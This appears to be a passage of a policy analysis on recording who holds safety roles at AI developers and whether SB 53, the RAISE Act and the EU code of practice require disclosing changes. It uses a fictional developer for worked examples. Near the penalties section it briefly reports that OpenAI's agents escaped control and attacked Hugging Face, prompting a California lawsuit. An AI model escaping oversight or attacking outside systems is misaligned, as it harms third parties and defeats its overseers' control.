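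Profile data alone can't isolate safety roles. Many researchers at AI companies have generic titles such as "member of technical staff", and someone with a duty under a framework may list only their main job, as Kaplan might with chief science officer. Retention rates also track departures from the company rather than from the role, so a study would have counted Aleksander Mądry and Candela as retained when they stopped being Head of Preparedness. And if a company has five safety roles, one departure moves the rate by 20 percentage points, which makes comparisons between companies close to meaningless. A researcher could avoid some of these problems by starting from a separate list of who held each role and when, and using profiles mainly to fill gaps.

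### A workable record of role-holders

A spreadsheet is enough for such a list. It needs one row for each holder of each role, and whoever keeps it must add a new row when the holder changes instead of overwriting the old one. The three rows below use facts from earlier sections. The second also relies on Palazzolo's article *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, which uses "removes" in the headline and "reassigned" in the text. The record uses neither word and gives only the date.

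| Role | Governing document | Holder | Start | End | Source | Confidence | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Policy, versions 2.0 to 3.4 | Jared Kaplan | About October 15, 2024 | None known | Anthropic news post, October 15, 2024 | High that he took the post; medium that he still holds it | December 2026 |
| OpenAI: Head of Preparedness | Preparedness Framework, 2023 beta | Aleksander Mądry | By October 2023 | July 15–19, 2024 (staff told) | OpenAI announcement, October 2023; Palazzolo, July 23, 2024 | High on the holder; medium on the end date | December 2026 |
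| OpenAI: head of safety systems | Preparedness Framework, 2025 (presumably, as "safety organization leader") | Saachi Jain (interim) | Probably July 6–10, 2026 | None known | Wired's account of an internal memo, July 10, 2026 | Medium | December 2026 |

Each entry should give the version of the governing document, because a new version can change the job while the title stays the same. If nobody can name a document, the entry probably belongs in a separate list of notable departures. Dates should be no more precise than the evidence, so "by October 2023" is better than an invented date of 1 October. "None known" in the end column means no source reports an end. A vacancy gets its own row, with "vacant" as the holder.

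Each confidence rating should apply to a single claim, so the first row has separate ratings for whether Kaplan took the post and whether he still holds it. One workable scale is "high" for a clear statement by the company or two independent accounts, "medium" for one good account or an old but firm statement, and "low" for an inference from a title or a profile.

The last column, "Last checked," gives the date of the most recent search, while the source date is when somebody last confirmed the fact. A search that finds nothing new should change only the "Last checked" date. Otherwise an old fact will look recently confirmed.

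#### Corrections and requests for comment

A tracker should correct a wrong entry visibly, giving the date, the old text and the reason, so that anyone who copied the earlier version can see what changed. Rereading the whole entry after a correction is also worthwhile. Fortune updated Goldman's article the day after publication to add OpenAI's statement, but a later sentence still says that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, and quoting that sentence alone would be unfair to the company.

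Trackers can prevent some errors by asking the company before publishing. The question should be narrow enough for a press officer to answer in a line, such as "Is Jared Kaplan still the Responsible Scaling Officer under version 3.4 of your policy, and if not, who is and since when?" A broad question about commitment to safety will get a vague answer. The tracker should allow a reasonable time for a reply, perhaps five working days for a routine check, and record the question, the date and the full reply.

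If the company doesn't reply, the entry should say so and its confidence level should stay the same, because press offices ignore messages for many ordinary reasons. xAI didn't return FLI's survey in 2026, the first time it had failed to do so since the index began, but that alone doesn't show it had something to hide. If a company repeatedly doesn't answer questions about a specific role, that is worth reporting, without inferring a reason.

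#### Privacy of junior staff

A public record that names employees can do harm, particularly now that programs can compile one in minutes. Keenable's shortest list names 21 people, most of whom have no known safety role. The record should name senior officers, directors and trustees.

When a junior employee sits on an advisory committee for a year, the tracker can list the seat without the name, for example as "Safety Advisory Group, member, name withheld". Readers can still follow the committee's size and turnover. The tracker shouldn't record why anyone left unless the person has made the reason public and it bears on the role, and it should never record health or family circumstances.

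AI Watch has a loose policy of honouring some removal requests. A stricter policy would remove junior staff on request without asking for a reason, and would correct errors about senior officers but keep their entries. When junior staff choose to speak publicly, as the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 did, a tracker can name them as sources for what they said, but it does not need to name colleagues who stayed quiet.

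## Testing whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires disclosure

Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires an AI developer to tell the public who holds a safety role or that the holder has changed. Some changes could still trigger a duty under either law, mainly by making a developer's published framework untrue. New York will also collect a few names that it won't publish.

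SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so it can't apply to the changes at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. Most of its relevant duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

How the law applies to safety roles is open to interpretation, and no court is known to have ruled on it. The wording may also have changed, since California finished another round of AI bills at the end of September 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) covers those bills, but it is worth checking the current text before quoting a clause.

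### The clauses that could reach a safety role

The main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Clause (a) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects.

One of these, (a)(9), is "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out the rest. A developer could meet this by describing an officer's duties, but probably also by writing that senior leaders review compliance every quarter. The clause doesn't require a name or even a job title. Clause (a)(4) covers how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model, but doesn't require it to say who does the reviewing.

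Under (a)(6), the framework must cover how the developer updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. The developer chooses these criteria, and the clause doesn't require it to include the departure of a responsible officer. If the developer did include that, it would have to follow its own rule.

The duty to comply with the framework matters more than any of these, because it turns a developer's promises about roles into legal obligations.

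Clause (b) requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", (b)(2) gives it 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. This is the section's only deadline for telling the public about a change, and it applies to changes to the framework, not changes in staff.

Clause (c) requires a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. In it, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and the "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of its framework for that model. If the framework requires an officer's approval, the summary should arguably mention that the approval was given, though it wouldn't have to name the officer. The report must also give people a way to contact the developer. A tracker can use this to ask who holds a role, but the clause doesn't require the developer to answer.

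Clause (d) requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. It doesn't mention personnel.

Clause (e)(1) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that has never named its officer makes no false statement by staying silent when the officer leaves, but a company that still lists the officer months later might be making one.

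### Applying them to the three kinds of change

Suppose Norfield, the imaginary developer whose framework requires a Model Risk Officer to approve every release, is a large frontier developer.

If Hill hands the post to Dunn on March 1, SB 53 probably does not require Norfield to disclose the change. The framework is still accurate, Norfield is still complying with it, and the next transparency report can truthfully state that the officer approved the model.

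A vacancy is harder to assess. If Hill leaves on March 1, Dunn starts on June 1 and Norfield releases no models in between, it's difficult to find a violation. If Norfield releases a model on April 10 without an officer's approval, it has probably failed to comply with its own framework. It would have a defence if the framework allowed for a deputy, or if the chief executive had formally taken on the duty.

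A promise to "maintain" a post could make a vacancy itself a breach, but a court might well accept that maintaining a post allows time for a normal search for a successor.

Even for a clear breach, the law would require Norfield to get the approval or hold back the release, not to announce the vacancy. The public might learn of the vacancy from the April transparency report, where Norfield would have to omit the approval or risk making a false statement. Claiming the officer's approval when there was no officer would be about the strongest case under (e)(1) that could arise from a safety role.

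In a change of role, Hill stays but the head of product takes over the power to approve releases. Norfield then has to rewrite the framework, because the old text leaves that decision with Hill. The new text is arguably a material modification, and if so the public should see it within 30 days.

The delay could be longer if Norfield moves the power on March 1 but doesn't rewrite the text until May 1. Norfield would be out of compliance for those two months, and the 30 days may only start on May 1. The latest lawful publication date would then be May 31, 91 days after the power moved.

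All of these results depend heavily on how specific the framework is, as the table shows.

| Wording of the framework | Change of holder | Vacancy | Change of role |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hill, the Model Risk Officer, approves releases" | The text becomes wrong and needs an update, though probably not a material one | Possible breach if a release goes ahead | Probably a material modification |
| "The Model Risk Officer approves releases" | Nothing | Possible breach if a release goes ahead | Probably a material modification |
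| "Senior leaders approve releases" | Nothing | Nothing, as long as some senior leader approves | Nothing, if the new decision-maker is also a senior leader |

Under SB 53, a developer that names its safety officer takes on work and legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, and the law offers no reward for being specific about people. A vague developer isn't necessarily hiding anything, since it may want flexibility for ordinary reasons.

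The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's changes in 2026. Dylan Scandinaro's appointment as Head of Preparedness in February probably didn't require disclosure, because it filled a post. When Saachi Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke in July, the safety teams also got a new reporting line. That change would matter under (b)(2) only if OpenAI's SB 53 framework described the old reporting line. The same test applies to the disputed reorganisation of the preparedness team.

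### How large a change is "material"

This reading is most open to challenge on the word "material", because SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", as Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision*. A developer could argue that the term covers only changes to the framework as a whole, such as dropping a risk threshold, and that moving an approval from one executive to another doesn't count because the tests and safeguards stay the same. The counterargument is that the statute requires the framework to cover governance and the review of deployment decisions, so changing who decides changes part of what the developer must describe. This counterargument seems stronger than the developer's when the power moves to someone with a conflicting job, such as the head of product, but it is weaker when the power moves between two safety officers.

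For his own study, Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters any of six things, including who must carry it out. By that definition, almost any transfer of a framework duty would be material. He notes that a regulator needn't follow his definition, because it applies to single commitments while the statute concerns the whole framework.

In one of Zhu's worked examples, a developer replaced three named councils with "appropriate governance function", the phrase in Google DeepMind's current framework. Zhu codes this as a weakening of a governance commitment. A developer that made this edit today would struggle to argue that it was immaterial. But (b)(2) would cover only this first change, because once the vague phrase is in place, the company can move the decision from one body to another as often as it likes without changing the text.

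A published justification may also omit important changes. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what they had changed. The companies didn't fully identify 78% of the 67 material changes to governance commitments, the highest share of any category, and for 36% they didn't mention even the general type of change. Developers could leave out changes in the same way and still meet SB 53's duty, because a justification has to explain why a framework changed but needn't list each change. For example, a company might justify a new version as "clarifying responsibilities" without disclosing that an officer had lost a veto.

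Zhu also found no sign that SB 53 has helped so far. The accounts did not identify 60% of material changes of all kinds in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend. The coding also relied on language models, with no second human coder, though the main result held when other models repeated the work. Zhu stresses that calling a change silent implies nothing about motive.

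*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces in implementing the law. One co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Anthropic trustee. If the state asked for more detail on governance, more changes of role would show up in the frameworks.

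### Anthropic's two documents

A tracker has to know which document SB 53 applies to, because the law may not cover the best-known safety role. Anthropic wrote that its Frontier Compliance Framework, released in December 2025, would be its framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy", reflecting what the company considers best practice even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

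The voluntary policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) duties. Unless the compliance framework also gives the RSO a duty, leaving the post empty would break a promise to the public but probably wouldn't violate SB 53. Anthropic's announcement lists what the compliance framework covers, including risk tiers, protection of model weights and responses to safety incidents, but doesn't mention the RSO or any other post. The first step in assessing a change of RSO is therefore to search the compliance framework for the title.

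Anthropic has revised the compliance framework three times. Zhu reprints its changelog:

- **December 19, 2025 (version 1):** first version.
- **March 2, 2026 (version 1.1):** revised risk tiers, including new ones for harmful manipulation.
- **June 8, 2026 (version 1.2):** revised thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, and minor changes of terminology.
- **July 24, 2026 (version 2):** another revision of the automated-research threshold, to match version 3.4 of the voluntary policy, and minor corrections of terminology.

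None of these entries concerns who makes decisions. That's decent evidence that Anthropic made no large change to roles in the document, but readers can't check this because the three earlier texts are no longer on the portal where Anthropic publishes the framework. The framework commits Anthropic to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, although SB 53 does not require a changelog.

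The two documents also change at different times. Anthropic put its latest wording for the automated-research threshold into the voluntary policy on July 8 and into the compliance framework on July 24. Commitments can also move between the documents, so a duty that seems to have vanished from one may be in the other. According to Zhu, when Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026, its security audit commitments survived only in the compliance framework, in weaker form, and Anthropic didn't connect the two when it explained the rewrite.

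SB 53 might still apply to the voluntary policy in two ways. Its ban on misleading statements covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general, so a false claim that the RSO had approved a model could break the law whichever document created the post. A regulator could also argue that the voluntary policy is itself a frontier AI framework. The RAISE Act, which closely follows SB 53, defines such a framework as documented "technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit. Anthropic would answer that it has clearly said which document it offers for compliance. That answer is reasonable, and the public is better off if companies can publish ambitious voluntary policies without making every sentence enforceable.

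In the same post, Anthropic argued that SB 53 prevents developers from quietly abandoning transparency practices like Anthropic's. For a safety role, this is true only if the company has written the role into its legal framework.

### What other developers' frameworks commit them to

OpenAI similarly separates its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, from its older Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group's role in release decisions comes from the older document. To argue that SB 53 covers a change in the group, a tracker would need to find the same role in the Frontier Governance Framework.

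TensorFeed, a small technology site, says major developers generally use two documents, so the frameworks in the table may not be the only ones their developers rely on for SB 53. The table's entries combine Zhu's findings about revisions with what is known about who decides.

| Developer and current version | Who decides | How the developer accounts for updates |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Posts: chief AI officer, or director of alignment and risk | Changelog in an appendix |
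| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "The appropriate governance function" | List of changes in the document |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Executive officers or their delegates in the 2025 version; needs rechecking | Changelog in an appendix |
| xAI, June 2026 | Unnamed "risk owners" in the 2025 version; needs rechecking | Zhu found no account |

None of the frameworks is known to name a person. Meta's is the most specific, so if Meta moved the approval to another post, its framework would be wrong until it changed the text. Google DeepMind could make a similar change without editing its framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes the related criticism that the frameworks five leading developers published or updated as legal deadlines approached sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

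Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In the February 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every 12 months, the minimum in clause (b)(1), and its changelog attributes the change to aligning with regulatory obligations. Microsoft therefore seems to have slowed its voluntary schedule to match a legal minimum, which could leave a description of who does what out of date for longer.

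xAI raises a possible compliance question. Zhu counted 44 material changes between its December 2025 and June 2026 frameworks and found no changelog, announcement or other account of them. If xAI is a large frontier developer and those changes amount to a material modification, SB 53 required a justification within 30 days. Zhu's count doesn't prove a violation, because his test isn't the legal one and xAI may have published a justification that he didn't find. It would be worth asking the company.

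### Redactions and staff who report a vacancy

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish under section 22757.12, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Employee privacy isn't a listed ground, although a privacy statute might justify a redaction under the last one. A developer that redacted an officer's name would also have to describe the redaction, give its reasons as far as it could, and keep the full text for five years. Leaving the name out from the start is much easier, because the developer doesn't have to reveal or justify the omission.

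Staff are more likely than outsiders to know that a role is empty. Under California Labor Code section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for disclosing information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of SB 53, even if the employee is mistaken. A Norfield evaluator who reports that a model was released while the Model Risk Officer's post was vacant would have a good claim to protection. The claim would be weaker if the evaluator reported only the vacancy, which may not break any rule by itself.

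The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but calls the term's scope ambiguous. A recruiter who knows that the search for a new officer has stalled might not qualify. According to the institute, all employees are still protected, presumably by California's general whistleblower law, when they report a violation of SB 53's requirements.

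Section 1107.1 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, but not to journalists or trackers. A tracker who asks a safety employee to confirm a vacancy should therefore make clear that this section doesn't protect the employee's answer.

Developers also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* reports that the company must update the employee who made the report monthly on its investigation and share disclosures with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any the employee has accused. A report of an unfilled role should reach the board within about three months.

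An employee's report about a vacant safety post may never reach the public. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Attorney General to produce a yearly report on these disclosures, but the information must be anonymised and aggregated. Readers might learn that staff had reported several violations, but not that one concerned a vacant post or which company it involved.

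### Penalties, enforcement and federal pre-emption

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that breaks these rules, including by failing to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a tracker who finds a violation can report it but can't sue the company under this section.

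Even the maximum penalty is small for these companies, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue that makes a developer "large". It's also unclear how a court would count violations. If Norfield released four models while it had no officer, the court might find one violation or four. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) notes that what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework "remains legally unclear".

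Controlplane Labs' blog post *They Asked for Regulation* argues that the industry failed to follow its own rules within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Its example is OpenAI's release on February 5, 2026 of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had classified as high-risk for cybersecurity. The allegation concerns safeguards, not roles, and no regulator is known to have endorsed it.

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known as of early December 2026. California's largest known case against an AI developer concerns the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. The state announced a subpoena in September, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) says the Attorney General's office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI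 on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the incident.

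The complaint still shows what a case about a vacant safety role would probably look like. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies. In a case about a vacancy, the state would likewise compare what the company had told people about its oversight with what its staff were doing. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If the state can't easily get such records with a subpoena, outsiders are unlikely to get them by asking.

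Congress could override state laws like SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose analysis runs to June 2026, reports that the US government has stated a goal of creating a federal framework that pre-empts state laws. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes several steps in this direction that month, including a White House executive order on advanced AI, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and a proposal from OpenAI for a federal framework. Anthropic also wants a federal transparency standard.

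SB 53 nevertheless appears to have remained in force. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted it among three enacted state laws, along with New York's and Illinois's, and in November the Carnegie report was advising California on how to implement it. A federal law could still change the answers given here, so a tracker should record both the date of an event and the date it assessed whether there was a duty to disclose it.

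### What New York's RAISE Act adds

New York's governor approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended act covers large frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

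Much of the RAISE Act matches SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical, though the wording differs slightly. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A regulator could use "in detail" and "handles" to ask for more than "senior leaders approve releases". A framework that names posts is easier to test, but it still wouldn't have to name the people who hold them.

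New York's RAISE Act has the same 30-day rule for material modifications as SB 53, and the same ban on misleading statements with the same exception. Neither law defines "material modification." Penalties under the RAISE Act are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The state's attorney general enforces the act, which gives private parties no right to sue. It lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to Davis Polk, another law firm.

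The main difference between the two laws is that the RAISE Act requires a filing. A large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the company's names and addresses, its major owners, and the names and contact details of its main, second and third contacts. The main contact receives the government's inquiries about the act.

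This is the only provision in either law that requires a developer to identify individual staff. The contacts don't need to have any safety duties, so a company could choose three lawyers. But if Norfield listed Hill as its main contact, the filing would show that Hill worked there and dealt with the regulator on that date.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when there's a "material change" in the information. Replacing the main contact would probably count as a material change, since the office would otherwise send its questions to someone who had left. Replacing the third contact is less likely to count. The act doesn't specify how many days developers have to renew, but the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a required statement or correct false information.

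The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the act keeps the three contacts' information off it. An outsider could try requesting that information under the state's freedom of information law. The act exempts reports of safety incidents and internal risk assessments from such requests, but has no similar exemption for disclosure statements. The office might still withhold the names on general privacy grounds, and nobody can test this until developers have filed.

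The new office could require more disclosure without another vote in the legislature. It decides what information the disclosure statement must contain, and the act also lets it consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use those powers to ask developers who approves releases and to require an update when that person changes. A developer might object that this goes beyond the act, because the text doesn't mention safety officers. Trackers who want the information could argue for this requirement when the office consults on its rules.

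## Testing whether the EU code of practice requires disclosure

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require any company to tell the public who holds a safety role. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter are expected to document how they divide responsibility for severe risks, keep that description current and show it to a regulator. A developer could therefore have to report a reorganisation to the EU regulator even if California law allowed it to keep the change private.

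The chapter is about "systemic risks", which include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and the manipulation of whole populations.

### A voluntary code backed by a binding law

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It has no clause on who inside the company must do this. The code, published on July 10, 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties in much more detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as adequate for showing compliance.

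The code's objectives, which Future of Life Institute reproduces, state that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the Act lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance but reserves its formal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which the EU publishes in its Official Journal. Presumably, a signatory that breaks its commitment by departing from one of the code's measures has also broken the law only if it falls short of the Act itself.

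The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. That extension does not cover models released since the duties took effect. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24.

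The office is small for this job. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter had wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

#### Who has signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Most of the 21 probably have no duties under that chapter, because it covers only the most advanced models and its drafters assumed it would apply to between five and 15 providers. TechInformed counted more than 25 signatories soon after the code came out. Companies can withdraw at any time, so a tracker should check the list for the date in question.

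Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code, and TechInformed found no Chinese developers on the list of signatories. The Act still applies to these companies if they offer such models in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that hasn't signed the code must show compliance by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects the company to explain why those measures are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

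GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the code also informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives. So Meta may well have to explain to the AI Office who is responsible for what, but it hasn't promised to organise itself the way the code describes.

### How a change should reach the AI Office

Three measures matter here, and Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the full text of each.

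Measure 1.1 requires a signatory's framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The code doesn't define how specific this description must be. It asks for only a "high-level description" of the company's processes and of some safeguards, but doesn't use "high-level" when it covers responsibilities, so a regulator could argue that the drafters wanted more detail there. On that reading, a phrase like Google DeepMind's "the appropriate governance function" would be too vague if the version sent to the AI Office contained nothing more. Even that reading seems to require the company to name posts or bodies, not people.

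Measure 1.3 requires the signatory to update the framework "as appropriate" to keep this information current. Each update needs a version number, the date of the change and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. SB 53 requires a justification only for material modifications, so the code is broader on this point.

The company must also reassess the whole framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it has been or will be materially undermined. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them.

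Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and to every update, within five business days of the company confirming it. A text is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The five days therefore start at internal sign-off, which can come well after the change that the text describes.

Suppose Norfield, the imaginary developer, has signed the code. On March 1 it moves the power to approve releases from its Model Risk Officer, Hill, to the head of product. Its lawyers redraft the framework, and the board approves the new text on April 20. If there are no public holidays that week, the AI Office must have the text by April 27, which is 57 days after the power moved. Norfield meets the five-day deadline if it sends the text by then. Whether it updated the framework quickly enough depends on what "as appropriate"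 means, and the code doesn't set a number of days for that.

### Measure 8.1 and its four responsibilities

Commitment 8 sets out what the description must contain. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to clearly define who manages systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation", including who holds four particular responsibilities. Signatories divide these among the board or another independent body, the executives, the operational teams and any internal or external auditors, as suits the company.

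The code also offers a safe harbour. A signatory counts as fulfilling Measure 8.1 if it meets all four conditions in the last column, as appropriate for the risks of its models. Small and medium-sized companies get easier versions.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Condition for the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | Belongs to a specific board committee or a suitable independent body |
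| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Belongs to executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking the risk management, including conducting risk assessments | Belongs to at least one executive who is not also responsible for research, product development or similar core business |
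| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the risk management is adequate | Belongs to a suitable party, such as a head of internal audit, with an audit function behind it |

This presumption is much narrower than the one the AI Act reserves for harmonised standards. It establishes only that the company has followed Measure 8.1.

The ownership and monitoring conditions are meant to work together. The head of research has to answer for the risks that research creates, because nobody else can change the work as quickly. Someone who isn't under pressure to ship the model then has to check the result. If one executive does both, the company has a risk owner but no independent monitor.

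It's less clear who counts as an executive. The code refers to members of the "management body in its executive function", which it defines as a corporate organ appointed under national law that sets strategy and manages the company day to day. That fits a European company with a formal management board better than an American one, where officers run the business and may not sit on any such organ. The code's examples are broader than its definition. They include a chief risk officer and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", and many American companies have dozens of vice-presidents.

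### Applying the measures to the three kinds of change

If Hill hands the post of Model Risk Officer to Dunn, Norfield doesn't have to update or send anything unless its framework names Hill. Whether or not it does, Norfield keeps the presumption as long as Dunn doesn't also run research or product development. If Dunn does, Norfield can lose the presumption even though the Model Risk Officer's duties haven't changed.

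A vacancy doesn't alter the framework's text either, but it can remove the facts that the presumption depends on. If Hill was the only executive responsible for monitoring, then nobody holds the duty after Hill leaves on March 1, and Norfield can't rely on the presumption until it appoints Dunn or gives the duty to an acting officer. A short gap probably doesn't breach Measure 8.1, since Norfield has still defined the responsibility clearly. A long one could give Norfield reasonable grounds to think that its adherence is suffering, which would trigger an early assessment under Measure 1.3. The code doesn't require signatories to send these assessments to the AI Office, so the office might learn of the vacancy only if it asked or Norfield changed its framework.

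The measures are best at catching a change of role. When the head of product takes over Hill's power to approve releases, the old description becomes wrong, and Norfield has to correct it, log the change and give the AI Office the new text. Nobody has to argue about whether the change is "material", as they would under SB 53. Norfield could again avoid all this by writing a vague framework, but it would then have to defend that framework as a clear definition of responsibilities.

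### OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the newly titled vice-president of research and safety. The code gives a "Head of Research" as an example of an executive who owns risk, and a vice-president for the safety framework as an example of one who monitors it. Glaese's title resembles both. If OpenAI's framework makes Glaese responsible for monitoring risk, the company appears to fail the third condition and can't use the presumption for Measure 8.1.

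Nobody outside OpenAI and the AI Office is known to have established that it does. The condition requires "at least one" executive, and OpenAI may have given the duty to someone else, such as a senior legal or security officer. But monitoring includes conducting risk assessments, and many of the people who do that work presumably now report to Glaese. An executive elsewhere in the company could still formally hold the duty and depend on Glaese's staff to carry it out.

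Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, is another candidate. Jain isn't known to run any research outside safety, and the condition doesn't restrict whom the monitoring executive reports to. On a literal reading, then, Jain could qualify while reporting to Glaese. But signatories accept that the AI Office will read the measures in light of their purpose, and a monitor whose manager runs research is not very independent. It's also doubtful whether an interim head two or more levels below the chief executive belongs to the management body.

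Assigning the duty to someone more senior wouldn't help much. The commentator aidatumpoint writes that Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, whose job fits the exclusion even more clearly. Sam Altman is responsible for everything, including research and product development.

Part of the reorganisation fits the code rather well. Mark Chen wanted safety work to shape decisions about models earlier and more directly, and the ownership condition is that the people who run research also answer for its risks. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an independent board committee, also seems to fit the oversight condition well. The only open question is whether a separate executive still does the monitoring.

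Even if none does, that wouldn't establish a breach. The presumption is one way to fulfil Measure 8.1, and the measure's main text doesn't require research and monitoring to be separate. OpenAI could argue that it has defined the four responsibilities clearly and relies on the board committee and outside auditors for independence. If the AI Office rejected that argument, OpenAI would have failed to follow one measure of a voluntary code. The office would then have to decide whether the company had also failed to reduce systemic risk as the Act requires. The AI Office has made no known public finding on any of this.

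The old structure may have had the same problem. It isn't publicly known whether Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, held the monitoring duty under the code, so it would be wrong to assume that OpenAI met the condition until July and then stopped.

#### Whether OpenAI had to update its framework

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework it maintains under the code. It published the summary on May 28, six weeks before the news of the reorganisation. Measure 1.3 required OpenAI to update the full framework if it gave a duty to a post that has since changed or described the old reporting line, but not if its description of who is responsible for what is still accurate.

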